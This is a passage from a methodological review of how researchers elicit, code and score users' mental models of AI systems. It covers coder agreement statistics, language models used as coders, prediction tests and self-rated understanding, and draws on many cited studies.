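That shortcut seems risky with only 12 participants. A study that small could miss a fairly strong relationship between descriptions and performance, or find a strong one by chance. The relationship might also hold only for the task the researchers tested it on.

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a review of 88 studies, found that the type of system and the habits of a research community shaped researchers' choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true of studies on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. The review's nine practical guidelines are meant to get researchers to choose more deliberately and to make their studies easier to compare.

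Habit is not always a bad reason to choose a method. If everyone who studies driver assistance asks the same questions, their results are at least comparable with one another. The difficulty comes when someone compares results across fields. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods into four families:

- answers to a researcher's questions, as in interviews
- accounts that participants lead themselves, as in thinking aloud or teach-back
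- structured judgements, such as comprehension scales and prediction tests
- things that participants make or arrange, such as drawings or sorted cards.

They point out that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. Participants asked to draw Netflix can draw a monster, while a rule-building task would let them express only rules.

### Descriptions of chatbots and agents

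Researchers still use interviews and written questions to study newer systems. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied what users know, and what they want to know, about an agentic chatbot, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Asking what users want to know is useful because it shows which gaps in their knowledge they are aware of, but it can't reveal the gaps they don't notice. For example, a programmer who is sure that a coding agent can't read files listed in .gitignore has no reason to ask about it.

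Sanchez, Yun and colleagues think agents will make elicitation harder because they adapt and act across a user's files, applications and the web. A user describing how "the system" works could mean the language model, the software around it or the services it connects to, and may not distinguish between them. They propose a workshop where researchers would practise in pairs, with one trying to elicit the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator, using whichever method they preferred.

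People also reveal beliefs about an agent in the instructions they write for it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, recruited 16 professionals from their own institution who had a lot of experience with AI. Each participant chose a project that would take a new team member a few months, such as designing a script-writing assistant. They then spent 20 minutes writing instructions for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing them for an AI, in varying order. The researchers told them only that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models (at the time Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5), and could write and run code, search the internet and write documents. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed participants about the differences between the two sets of instructions.

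Instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 for a human colleague. All 16 participants told the AI in detail what to produce, and half told it which sources to use. Many also told it when to stop and check with them. With a human colleague, they tended to describe the goal and let the colleague decide how to reach it.

In the interviews, participants said they expected an AI to follow instructions literally but miss their purpose, and to keep going when it should stop and ask. They thought it knew a great deal but might apply the wrong knowledge, and that it could read almost any amount of material. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, gave the AI a list of city departments and other sources to consult. He would have left these out for a person, because he would only hire someone who already knew where to look.

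The instructions would have been hard to interpret without the interviews, in which participants gave different reasons for writing more for an AI than for a colleague. One reason was that the AI needs more guidance, and another was that it doesn't mind reading more. The first implies a much lower opinion of the AI than the second. Participants also kept instructions for colleagues short, partly because they did not want to overwhelm them or seem rude.

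One participant told the AI to explore as widely as it saw fit, but nobody told a colleague this, because they assumed a colleague would do so anyway. People describing a system may likewise leave out the beliefs they are most confident in because these seem too obvious to mention. Comparing two sets of instructions from the same person reveals omissions that can't be seen in a single description.

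No AI carried out the instructions, so the study cannot show whether participants were right about what an AI would need. Some of their beliefs probably came from their circumstances. One belief was that the agents' time was free, and Petridis and colleagues suspect this arose because employees of a large technology company rarely see what the computing costs. They also call their results a snapshot, since better models may need less detailed instructions. Researchers could test whether the detail was necessary at the time of the study by giving the same models both sets of instructions and comparing the work.

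## Turning descriptions into scores

Researchers usually turn each description into a number so that they can compare descriptions from people who saw different explanations. They write an answer key, split each description into statements, mark the statements against the key, check that two coders agree, and combine the marks. Reasonable choices at each step can lead to different conclusions about which of two people understands a system better.

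### Marking statements against a key

An answer key is the researchers' list of true statements about the system. For the lender in the earlier example, the key could have five items, one for each of the three inputs (income, credit record and guarantor) and one for each of two rules. The first rule is that a guarantor is enough for approval, and the second is that a high income with a clean record is also enough.

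This key must be right because the lender is invented. With a learned system, researchers have to test what is true of it or rely on what its designers say. Anderson and colleagues based their key on four ideas that the designers of the game-playing agent "wanted the agent to abide by". But training does not always produce what designers want, so participants could lose marks for noticing an exception, such as an attack on a weak target.

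The next step is to split each description into statements. Hoffman and colleagues suggest listing its concepts, the relations between them, and the propositions these form. In their example, an expert's three-sentence explanation of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft).

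Suppose User A writes that the lender looks at income and guarantors, and that either a high income or a guarantor is enough. User B writes that it looks at income, credit record and guarantors, and that applicants need all three. A coder might mark them like this:

| User | Statement | Type | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Income matters | input | correct |
| A | Having a guarantor matters | input | correct |
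| A | A guarantor is enough | rule | correct |
| A | A high income is enough | rule | incorrect |
| B | Income matters | input | correct |
| B | The credit record matters | input | correct |
| B | Having a guarantor matters | input | correct |
| B | Applicants need all three | rule | incorrect |

Coders also need a way to record uncertainty. In the music study, Kulesza and colleagues had separate codes for participants who said they didn't know how the recommender worked, were unsure of their answer, or needed more detail. Participants given the soundest explanation sheets averaged 7.0 of these codes, compared with 3.3 for the others. The codes did not affect anyone's score, so a participant who admitted not knowing something scored the same as one who never mentioned it.

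### Checking that coders agree

Marking takes judgement, so two people usually mark some of the same descriptions independently. The simplest way to compare their marks is percentage agreement, the share of decisions on which they agree. The Jaccard index leaves out the cases in which neither coder applied a code. If X and Y are the sets of codes that the two coders applied, then

J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

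This is the number of codes that both applied, divided by the number that at least one of them applied. Cohen's kappa instead adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder applied the code at random but at their actual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

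Suppose two coders read 100 descriptions of the lender. They note whether each one mentions guarantors, which many do, and whether it says when the lender makes mistakes, which few do.

| | Mentions guarantors | Says when the lender makes mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 90% | 90% |
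| **Jaccard index** | 82% | 33% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.80 | 0.44 |

For the rare code, each coder says yes to 10 descriptions in 100, and the two coders agree on 90% of the descriptions. By chance, they would both say yes to 1% and both say no to 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The coders' agreement is high mainly because they seldom say yes.

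High agreement can also come with a low kappa in real data. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's marks with those of experts. The two agreed 93% of the time on one theme, but kappa was only 0.20. By convention, a kappa above about 0.6 counts as substantial agreement. When a code is very rare, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot, so it helps to report more than one statistic.

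The Jaccard index suits studies with many possible codes because it ignores codes that neither coder applied. The coders in Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues' *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) could choose from 72 codes but applied only about two to each message. Counting the 97% of codes that did not apply would have made almost any two coders appear to agree. Correlation is less suitable, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out, because it can be high even when coders rarely give the same mark. For example, if one coder always gives one point less than the other, their marks correlate perfectly but never match.

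In Kulesza and colleagues' study, two researchers coded a small part of the transcripts and discussed their disagreements. They then independently coded two complete transcripts, with a Jaccard index of 83%, and one of them coded the rest. Such a check shows that two people who have discussed the codes can apply them similarly, but not that the key is right.

### Scoring users A and B

By the method of the music study, correct statements minus incorrect ones, A and B both score 3 − 1 = 2.

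Researchers can also calculate precision, the share of a person's statements that are correct, and recall, the share of the key that the person stated. Precision roughly measures the soundness of a description, and recall roughly measures its completeness. Both users have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5.

Precision and completeness are easy to confuse. Hoffman and colleagues suggest calculating the percentage of the concepts, relations and propositions "in the user's explanation that are also in the expert's explanation", and say this could indicate completeness. Taken literally, this percentage measures precision instead. A user who wrote only that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft would score 100% if the expert's explanation included that fact.

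A rubric, which gives each part of the key a fixed share of the marks, does separate A from B. If inputs and rules each carry half the marks, A gets two thirds of the first half and half of the second, or 58.3%. B gets all of the first half and none of the second, or 50%. If inputs carry 80% of the marks, B scores higher than A.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus incorrect | 2 | 2 |
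| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Rubric: 50% inputs, 50% rules | 58.3% | 50% |
| Rubric: 80% inputs, 20% rules | 63.3% | 80% |
| Predictions that match the lender, if all eight cases are equally likely | 87.5% | 50% |

The ranking changes when inputs carry 60% of the marks. Both rubrics are plausible. A regulator who wants to know whether applicants realise that the lender checks their credit record might reasonably give most of the marks to inputs. But A predicts the lender's decisions far better, and only one of the five scores reflects this.

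Deducting marks for false statements would not help, because each user made one. A researcher could deduct more for B's false statement because it leads to more wrong predictions, but would then be scoring predictions rather than descriptions.

The scores also depend on how coders split the statements. If they treat "either a high income or a guarantor is enough" as a single false statement, A loses a correct statement and scores 1, while B still scores 2.

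Researchers can calculate scores under several weightings and report whether the result changes. Anderson and colleagues tried different values for the extra credit and deductions in their rubric and found little effect on how the groups compared. They did not report varying the values for the four main ideas. An average over 30 people may stay about the same even when individual rankings change, so this check supports comparisons between groups better than judgements about one person.

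### What a score can hide

A's description leaves out the credit record. A may not know that it matters, or may have thought it too obvious to mention, and A's recall score is the same either way. To help tell these apart, an interviewer could first ask whether anything else affects the decision, and only then ask about the credit record by name. The second question may give A the idea, so it is best to score answers to it separately from what A said unprompted.

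Talkative participants score higher. Someone who is right three times out of four scores 2 after four statements (three correct minus one incorrect) and 4 after eight, even if the longer description adds only detail. Kulesza and colleagues limited this by applying each code at most once per song, but a participant who mentioned loudness after each of eight songs could still earn eight points, while one who named five different features after a single song would earn one. Counting each distinct belief once would avoid this, although someone who repeats a belief eight times probably holds it more firmly.

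A net score also hides the number of mistakes. A person with ten correct statements and eight incorrect ones scores 2, the same as A and B, but has many more false beliefs. Reporting correct and incorrect statements separately solves this problem.

Vague statements are harder to score. "It looks at your finances" could earn credit for income, for the credit record, for both or for neither. When participants in Anderson and colleagues' study explained their predictions by calling an object the "biggest threat", the researchers could not tell whether they meant its health and firepower or just had a feeling about it. An interviewer can ask what the person meant. With written answers, researchers can mark such statements as unclear, then check whether the results change if all of them count as correct or none do.

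The key can also be wrong, particularly if researchers take it from an explanation rather than from tests of the system. With a key based on the misleading X-ray maps that Adebayo and colleagues studied, a doctor who correctly said that the model ignored the hospital's tag would lose points, and one who repeated what the map showed would gain them. Two coders could agree perfectly on these scores, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the error. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing each item on the key against the system.

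Coders who know which explanation a participant saw may be more generous in scoring unclear descriptions from the group they expect to do better. Blind coding, in which coders don't know the group, prevents this unless the descriptions reveal the group. In the game study, anyone who wrote about "reward bars" had clearly seen them. Researchers could replace such words before coding, though this might remove some of the meaning.

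### Using language models as coders

Marking hundreds of descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The recent studies below concern interviews, surveys and schoolwork. None marked descriptions of a machine-learning system against a key, but the task is similar.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read 60 interviews with maths teachers and give each a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for evidence of each of four mathematical ideas. With the first version of the instructions, 69% of its marks matched those two experts had agreed on (κ = 0.43). The researchers then refined the instructions using other interviews, told the model to work through the evidence in steps, and took the majority mark from ten runs. Agreement rose to 81% (κ = 0.61), but all four marks were right for only 45% of the interviews. A score that adds up many marks will therefore often be wrong for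 an individual, even if most of the marks are right.

Clear marking criteria seem to matter a good deal. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to improve agreement between automatic and human graders. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and AI reasoning, GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same grade as human graders on 87.4% of answers, while humans matched each other on 88.6%. Agreement can also vary within a single study. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) reports a kappa above 0.6 for three themes in audio transcripts but only moderate agreement on a fourth.

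Models can do badly at classifying the answers that reveal gaps in knowledge. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, had models sort 5,072 German survey answers into 22 categories, a task on which two human coders reached a kappa of 0.91. GPT-4o's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged about 0.7 across the categories. The model was very poor at recognising answers such as "don't know" or "???" as their own category, and often treated them as if there were no answer to classify. Further training on about 4,000 human-coded answers raised its score to 0.87, mostly by fixing this problem. But a study with 124 participants does not have that many coded answers to train on.

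Language models may also mark the writing instead of the understanding. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 answers by German ninth-graders to a physics question about why an astronaut in space can hear a colleague only when their helmets touch. An expert had rated the students' understanding and their use of language separately. GPT-4.1 gave the same mark for understanding as the expert in 72.5% of its runs, but marked too low in 23.0% and too high in 4.5%.

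In a test of GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and nine conventional classifiers, all eleven were more likely to give too low a mark to students who wrote less well, even when the expert had rated their understanding the same. The odds of too low a mark rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.9 for each point lost on a five-level language scale, though the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eleven. Earlier research found a similar bias in teachers, so human coders may share it. In studies of mental models, this bias could make an explanation look more effective than it is, because people who have just read one can borrow its vocabulary.

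All these comparisons treat the human marks as correct. Liu and colleagues questioned this by having three trained people and five language models code teachers' messages to an AI platform. The average Jaccard index was 0.52 between two people but 0.30 between a person and a model, which would normally count against the models. The researchers then showed an independent expert pairs of code sets for the same message without revealing their source. When the expert had a preference, it was for the human's set 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

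For some codes, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well, but the expert thought they had applied the code too rarely. For others, the expert strongly preferred the human coding, especially when a message only implied what the teacher was trying to do. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of cases, but GPT-4o in only 39.8%. These results depend on one expert's judgement, and another might have sided with the human coders more often.

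Agreement among models is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistakes. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports a median kappa of 0.88 among three language models that coded students' survey answers, using a version of the statistic for more than two coders. It stresses that this agreement shows the coding is reliable, not that it matches human judgement.

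Models can also propose the codes themselves, which is useful when researchers don't know in advance what people believe. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and human coders each invented categories for 903 answers from doctoral students. The match between their groupings, measured by the adjusted Rand index (0 is chance and 1 is identical), averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 depending on the survey question. Only one person coded each question, so it is unclear whether two people would have agreed more closely.

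A researcher who wants to use a model to mark descriptions of an AI system could first have people mark a sample without seeing the model's marks, then compare the two sets code by code. Tang and colleagues also suggest running the model several times and having a person check any marks that vary. This catches inconsistent marks, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

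## Checking descriptions against users' predictions

Someone may describe a system well but fail to predict what it will do next, as happened with the game-playing agent. Researchers can check for this by asking people to predict a system's outputs and comparing the predictions with what the system does. This method needs no answer key or coders, but researchers have to choose the test cases carefully, because people can often predict outputs without knowing anything about the system.

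### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

A user can predict a system's decision correctly but be wrong about how a change to the input would affect it, or the reverse. Suppose an applicant to the lender has a high income, a blemished credit record and no guarantor. User A, who thinks a high income or a guarantor is enough, wrongly predicts approval. User B, who thinks applicants need a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, correctly predicts refusal. The researcher then tells both users that the lender refused the applicant, and asks what it would have decided if the applicant had a guarantor. This time A correctly predicts approval, and B wrongly predicts another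 refusal.

In both tests, a prediction is correct if it matches the system's output, even if that output is a mistake. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applied this rule when people predicted how a model would classify pictures of birds. Participants who recognised a bird but did not foresee that the model would misclassify it earned no credit.

### What to compare a score with

Some people score well by luck. Someone who guesses the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions has about a 4% chance of getting at least 12 right, so about two people in a group of 50 guessers would get that many right.

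People can also score highly by using common sense. Suppose an image classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly. Someone who has never seen it will predict 90% of its outputs by naming what is in each picture. Researchers can prevent this by choosing photographs so that the classifier gets half of them wrong. Someone who names what is in each picture will then score only 50%. Someone who predicts all of the classifier's correct outputs and 40% of its mistakes would score 70% on this balanced test but 94% on ordinary photographs. The balanced score is a better measure of what they know about this particular classifier, though the ordinary score better shows how rarely it will surprise them.

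Balancing does not completely remove the advantage of familiarity, because the same cases may be hard for both people and classifiers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, instead of people, to predict text classifiers' outputs on balanced cases. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of a classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its outputs. People may not do the same, but this is a good reason to measure how well they predict without explanations and count only the improvement with explanations.

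The explanations must not reveal the answers, so Colin and colleagues tested people on new photographs without showing them explanations. In a counterfactual test, people can keep looking at the explanation of the original output because they are predicting the output for a changed input.

### Comparing explanation methods

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built these controls into an experiment with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks. Some networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

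In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered versions of up to 32 cases, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them. The researchers balanced the cases by whether the network was right, and chose alterations that had a 50% chance of changing its output.

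The table shows students' accuracy without explanations and how many percentage points each kind of explanation added. The researchers grouped the same 2,166 responses by type of data and by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
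| A rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Small edits that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

(Bold marks a statistically significant change.)

Only two of the 20 changes were significant, and about one would be significant by chance if none of the explanations helped. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed useful improvements. Students also predicted the same cases twice, so practice may explain some of the gains.

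Some students found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they made their predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), researchers tried to reduce this problem by alternating between teaching and testing.

One test sentence shows how little an explanation of one output may reveal about another. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated an altered version, about a "teary" film that was "vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had listed the three words that changed, but gave each a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. Its explanation therefore did not suggest that changing them would reverse the rating. After seeing one explanation or another, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this sentence. The altered sentence barely makes sense, so the result may not apply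 to changes that a real reviewer would make.

### Simple models that people can see

A more direct way to help people predict a model's output is to make the model simple and show them how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others did not. The models predicted the same prices for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

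The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who had no model. For each apartment, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who had a model but didn't see its formula.

People who could predict the model better did not make better use of it. When pricing ordinary apartments, people who saw the formula of a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's predictions unchanged.

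The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high, because it added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Making that low guess first may have kept their own estimates down, in which case a false belief about the model led them to a better decision.

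This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw the formula also corrected the model less in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess its predictions. The difference was no longer significant when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference was also not significant in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model.

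### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's scores at predicting a system's output indicate how well they make decisions with its help. They simulated an AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. It explained its judgements either with photographs of four similar plates or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

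In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves. The 18 who had no AI were right 46% of the time, the 19 who saw only its recommendations 68%, and the 65 who also saw explanations 74%. The table shows how accuracy varied with the type of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's decisions | 64% | 64% |
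| Judging the food when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food when the AI was wrong | **63%** | **48%** |

(Bold marks a statistically significant difference.)

The prediction results did not indicate that people would catch more mistakes with the photographs. Preferences also differed between the two tasks. Of the people predicting the AI, 62% preferred the version with photographs, but 63% of those judging the food preferred the version with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can simply accept its recommendation when making their own decision. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

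However, the prediction test was weak. People saw the true fat content and an explanation of the decision they were predicting. Anyone who always gave the true answer would have matched the AI 75% of the time, above the 64% that people achieved. The test may have measured how people read the explanations more than what they had learned about the AI. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiments can't show whether people who predict a system better also make better decisions with it.

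### Predicting how well a language model will do

Users of a language model often need to predict whether its answer will be right, rather than its exact words. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants rated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their rating. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks. People did not change their rating for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change it.

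They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs, and compared these estimates with the performance of eight larger models. Before rescaling, the score for each question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the estimated belief that the model will answer correctly, y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and α is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Using the model is worthwhile if b is at least α/(1 + α). If α is 1, people should use the model when they are at least 50% sure it will answer correctly. If α is 99, they should be at least 99% sure.

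GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best at the 50% threshold, with a score of 0.569, but worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. For example, people who see a model correctly track players swapping positions in a football team expect it to answer a nearly identical question correctly, but Llama-2 70B got one wrong. The evidence for a reversal is weak, however, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, and the scores depend on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs.

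Those models are now several generations old, but users still seem to generalise. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users applied their beliefs about an AI's reliability on one task to other tasks.

People also expect a language model to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They paid a bonus for accurate predictions. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People's predictions tended towards their own choices. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate.

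The researchers model a person's prediction as

ρa + (1 − ρ)h + rd

where a is the person's own choice, h is the average human choice, and d is how far the AI's choice is from that average. The weight ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is the share of the AI's difference from humans that they anticipate. Suppose people would put an average of $50 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $80, and one cautious person would put in $20. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.2, this person predicts that the AI will put in $41. An accurate prediction would require ρ to be 0 and r to be 1.

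This result helps show whether people expect an AI to answer as they would or to be right, which Yang and colleagues' work with photographs left open. Choices about risk have no correct answer, so people who predict that an AI will share their preferences cannot just be expecting it to be right.

### Do a language model's own explanations help?

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. Asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

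Workers on Mechanical Turk read such explanations and predicted the model's answers to new yes-or-no questions, or said that the explanation implied no answer. Their predictions were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no relation to how well it predicted the model's other answers (correlation of about 0.02).

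The researchers did not measure how well people would predict without explanations, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the 80% accuracy. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. People who knew the right answers to the new questions might therefore have done nearly as well without explanations, by predicting that the models would answer correctly.

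In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly without its explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is about 15 correct predictions out of 700 and could be due to chance, but the participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The choice of follow-up question mattered far more than the explanation. Without explanations, people predicted GPT-4 correctly 82% of the time when the new question only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but 36% of the time when it replaced an assumption behind the original. A researcher who used only one of these types of question could make people look very good or very bad at predicting GPT-4.

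Low effort probably does not explain such results. Levy and colleagues offered up to £5 extra for high scores, but participants still did little better than chance at identifying which deletion would change a model's reasoning.

An explanation may improve people's predictions of a model by giving them information about the question rather than about the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage of text. Giving it Llama-3's step-by-step reasoning about one question improved its predictions of Llama-3's answers to another question by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage. The study had no human participants, but researchers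 could use the same control with people by showing some of them another system's explanations.

### When descriptions and predictions disagree

A researcher who collects both a description and a set of predictions from the same person can get four combinations of results.

| Description | Predictions | What this suggests | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | An accurate mental model, at least for the cases tested | Cases where the system departs from common sense |
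| Good | Poor | The person is repeating an explanation, or knows which factors matter but not how they combine | Cases where two factors conflict |
| Poor | Good | The person knows more than they can say, or common sense is enough for these cases | Cases where common sense gives the wrong answer |
| Poor | Poor | The person knows little about the system, or misunderstood the tasks | Easy cases, to check that the instructions were clear |

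Suppose someone says only that the lender "approves people who seem reliable", but predicts 18 of 20 decisions correctly. The researcher could ask them to predict the decision for an applicant with a low income, a blemished record and a guarantor. Someone who judges only by a general impression of reliability may well predict a refusal. If the person predicts approval for this applicant and similar ones, they probably know more about guarantors than they said.

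Someone who has memorised the lender's two rules but predicts badly may not realise that a guarantor makes up for a blemished record, or may make mistakes when applying the rules quickly. Giving them more time would help distinguish these explanations. With language models, poor predictions can also result from randomness in the model's answers.

Researchers should be cautious about sorting individuals this way after a short test. Someone who can predict 75% of a system's outputs could easily get anywhere from 9 to 15 predictions right out of 16.

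### Should prediction be the final standard?

When users' predictions and descriptions disagree, researchers have good reason to trust the predictions. They can score predictions without judging what a participant meant, and articulate participants gain no advantage. They also don't need a correct account of how the system works, which they lack for language models, because they can run the system and compare its output with the predictions. And knowledge of a system seems of little use if people who have it can't anticipate what the system will do.

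But a correct prediction doesn't reveal the reason behind it. Someone who predicts a classifier's output by naming what is in the picture will do well until the classifier makes a mistake, which is when they most need to understand it. A prediction test can also miss a person's errors. Someone who gets 30 out of 30 randomly chosen cases right could still be wrong about nearly 10% of all cases, and those may be the ones that matter. Good predictions don't guarantee good decisions either, as the example of the overpriced apartment showed. Researchers who want to know whether people catch a system's mistakes should test that directly.

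Predictions are therefore better evidence of what people expect in the cases tested, but descriptions can help researchers decide which cases to test. A random sample of applicants can easily miss User A's mistake. Because A's description never mentions the credit record, a researcher who read it first could ask about an applicant with a high income, a blemished record and no guarantor, and would find the mistake with that one question.

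## Users' ratings of their own understanding

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate how well they understand a system. This rating is a measure of perceived understanding. Asking for it is much quicker than using descriptions or prediction tests, which take time to prepare and score.

Users can sincerely rate their own understanding far too high. User B thinks the lender approves only applicants who meet all three conditions. This rule is clear and simple, so B could honestly choose the top rating, even though the rule gives the wrong decision in half of the eight cases.

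### How researchers ask for ratings

The simplest method is to ask people to rate a single statement, such as "I understand how the model works", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People decide for themselves what counts as understanding, so one person may agree because they know how to use the system, and another because they know how it was trained.

Describing the points on the scale makes ratings easier to compare. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021) told participants what three points on a seven-point scale meant. A 1 meant they thought they could name the features a model has access to and what it predicts. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features. A 7 meant they thought they knew how much each value of a feature matters and how the features interact. Someone who gave a 7 for the lender's model would be claiming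 to know, for example, that a clean record helps only applicants with a high income and no guarantor.

Hoffman and colleagues developed a longer scale for satisfaction with an explanation, which they define as "the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system". After using a system, people rate eight statements about the explanation: that they understand it, that it is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals, and that it shows them how to use the system, shows how accurate the system is, and lets them judge when to trust it. A separate checklist is for researchers, who judge an explanation's quality without having used the system for a task.

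To test the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting on explainable AI whether each of nine draft statements was essential for measuring satisfaction. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the final version leaves it out. The statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86). Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad ones were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

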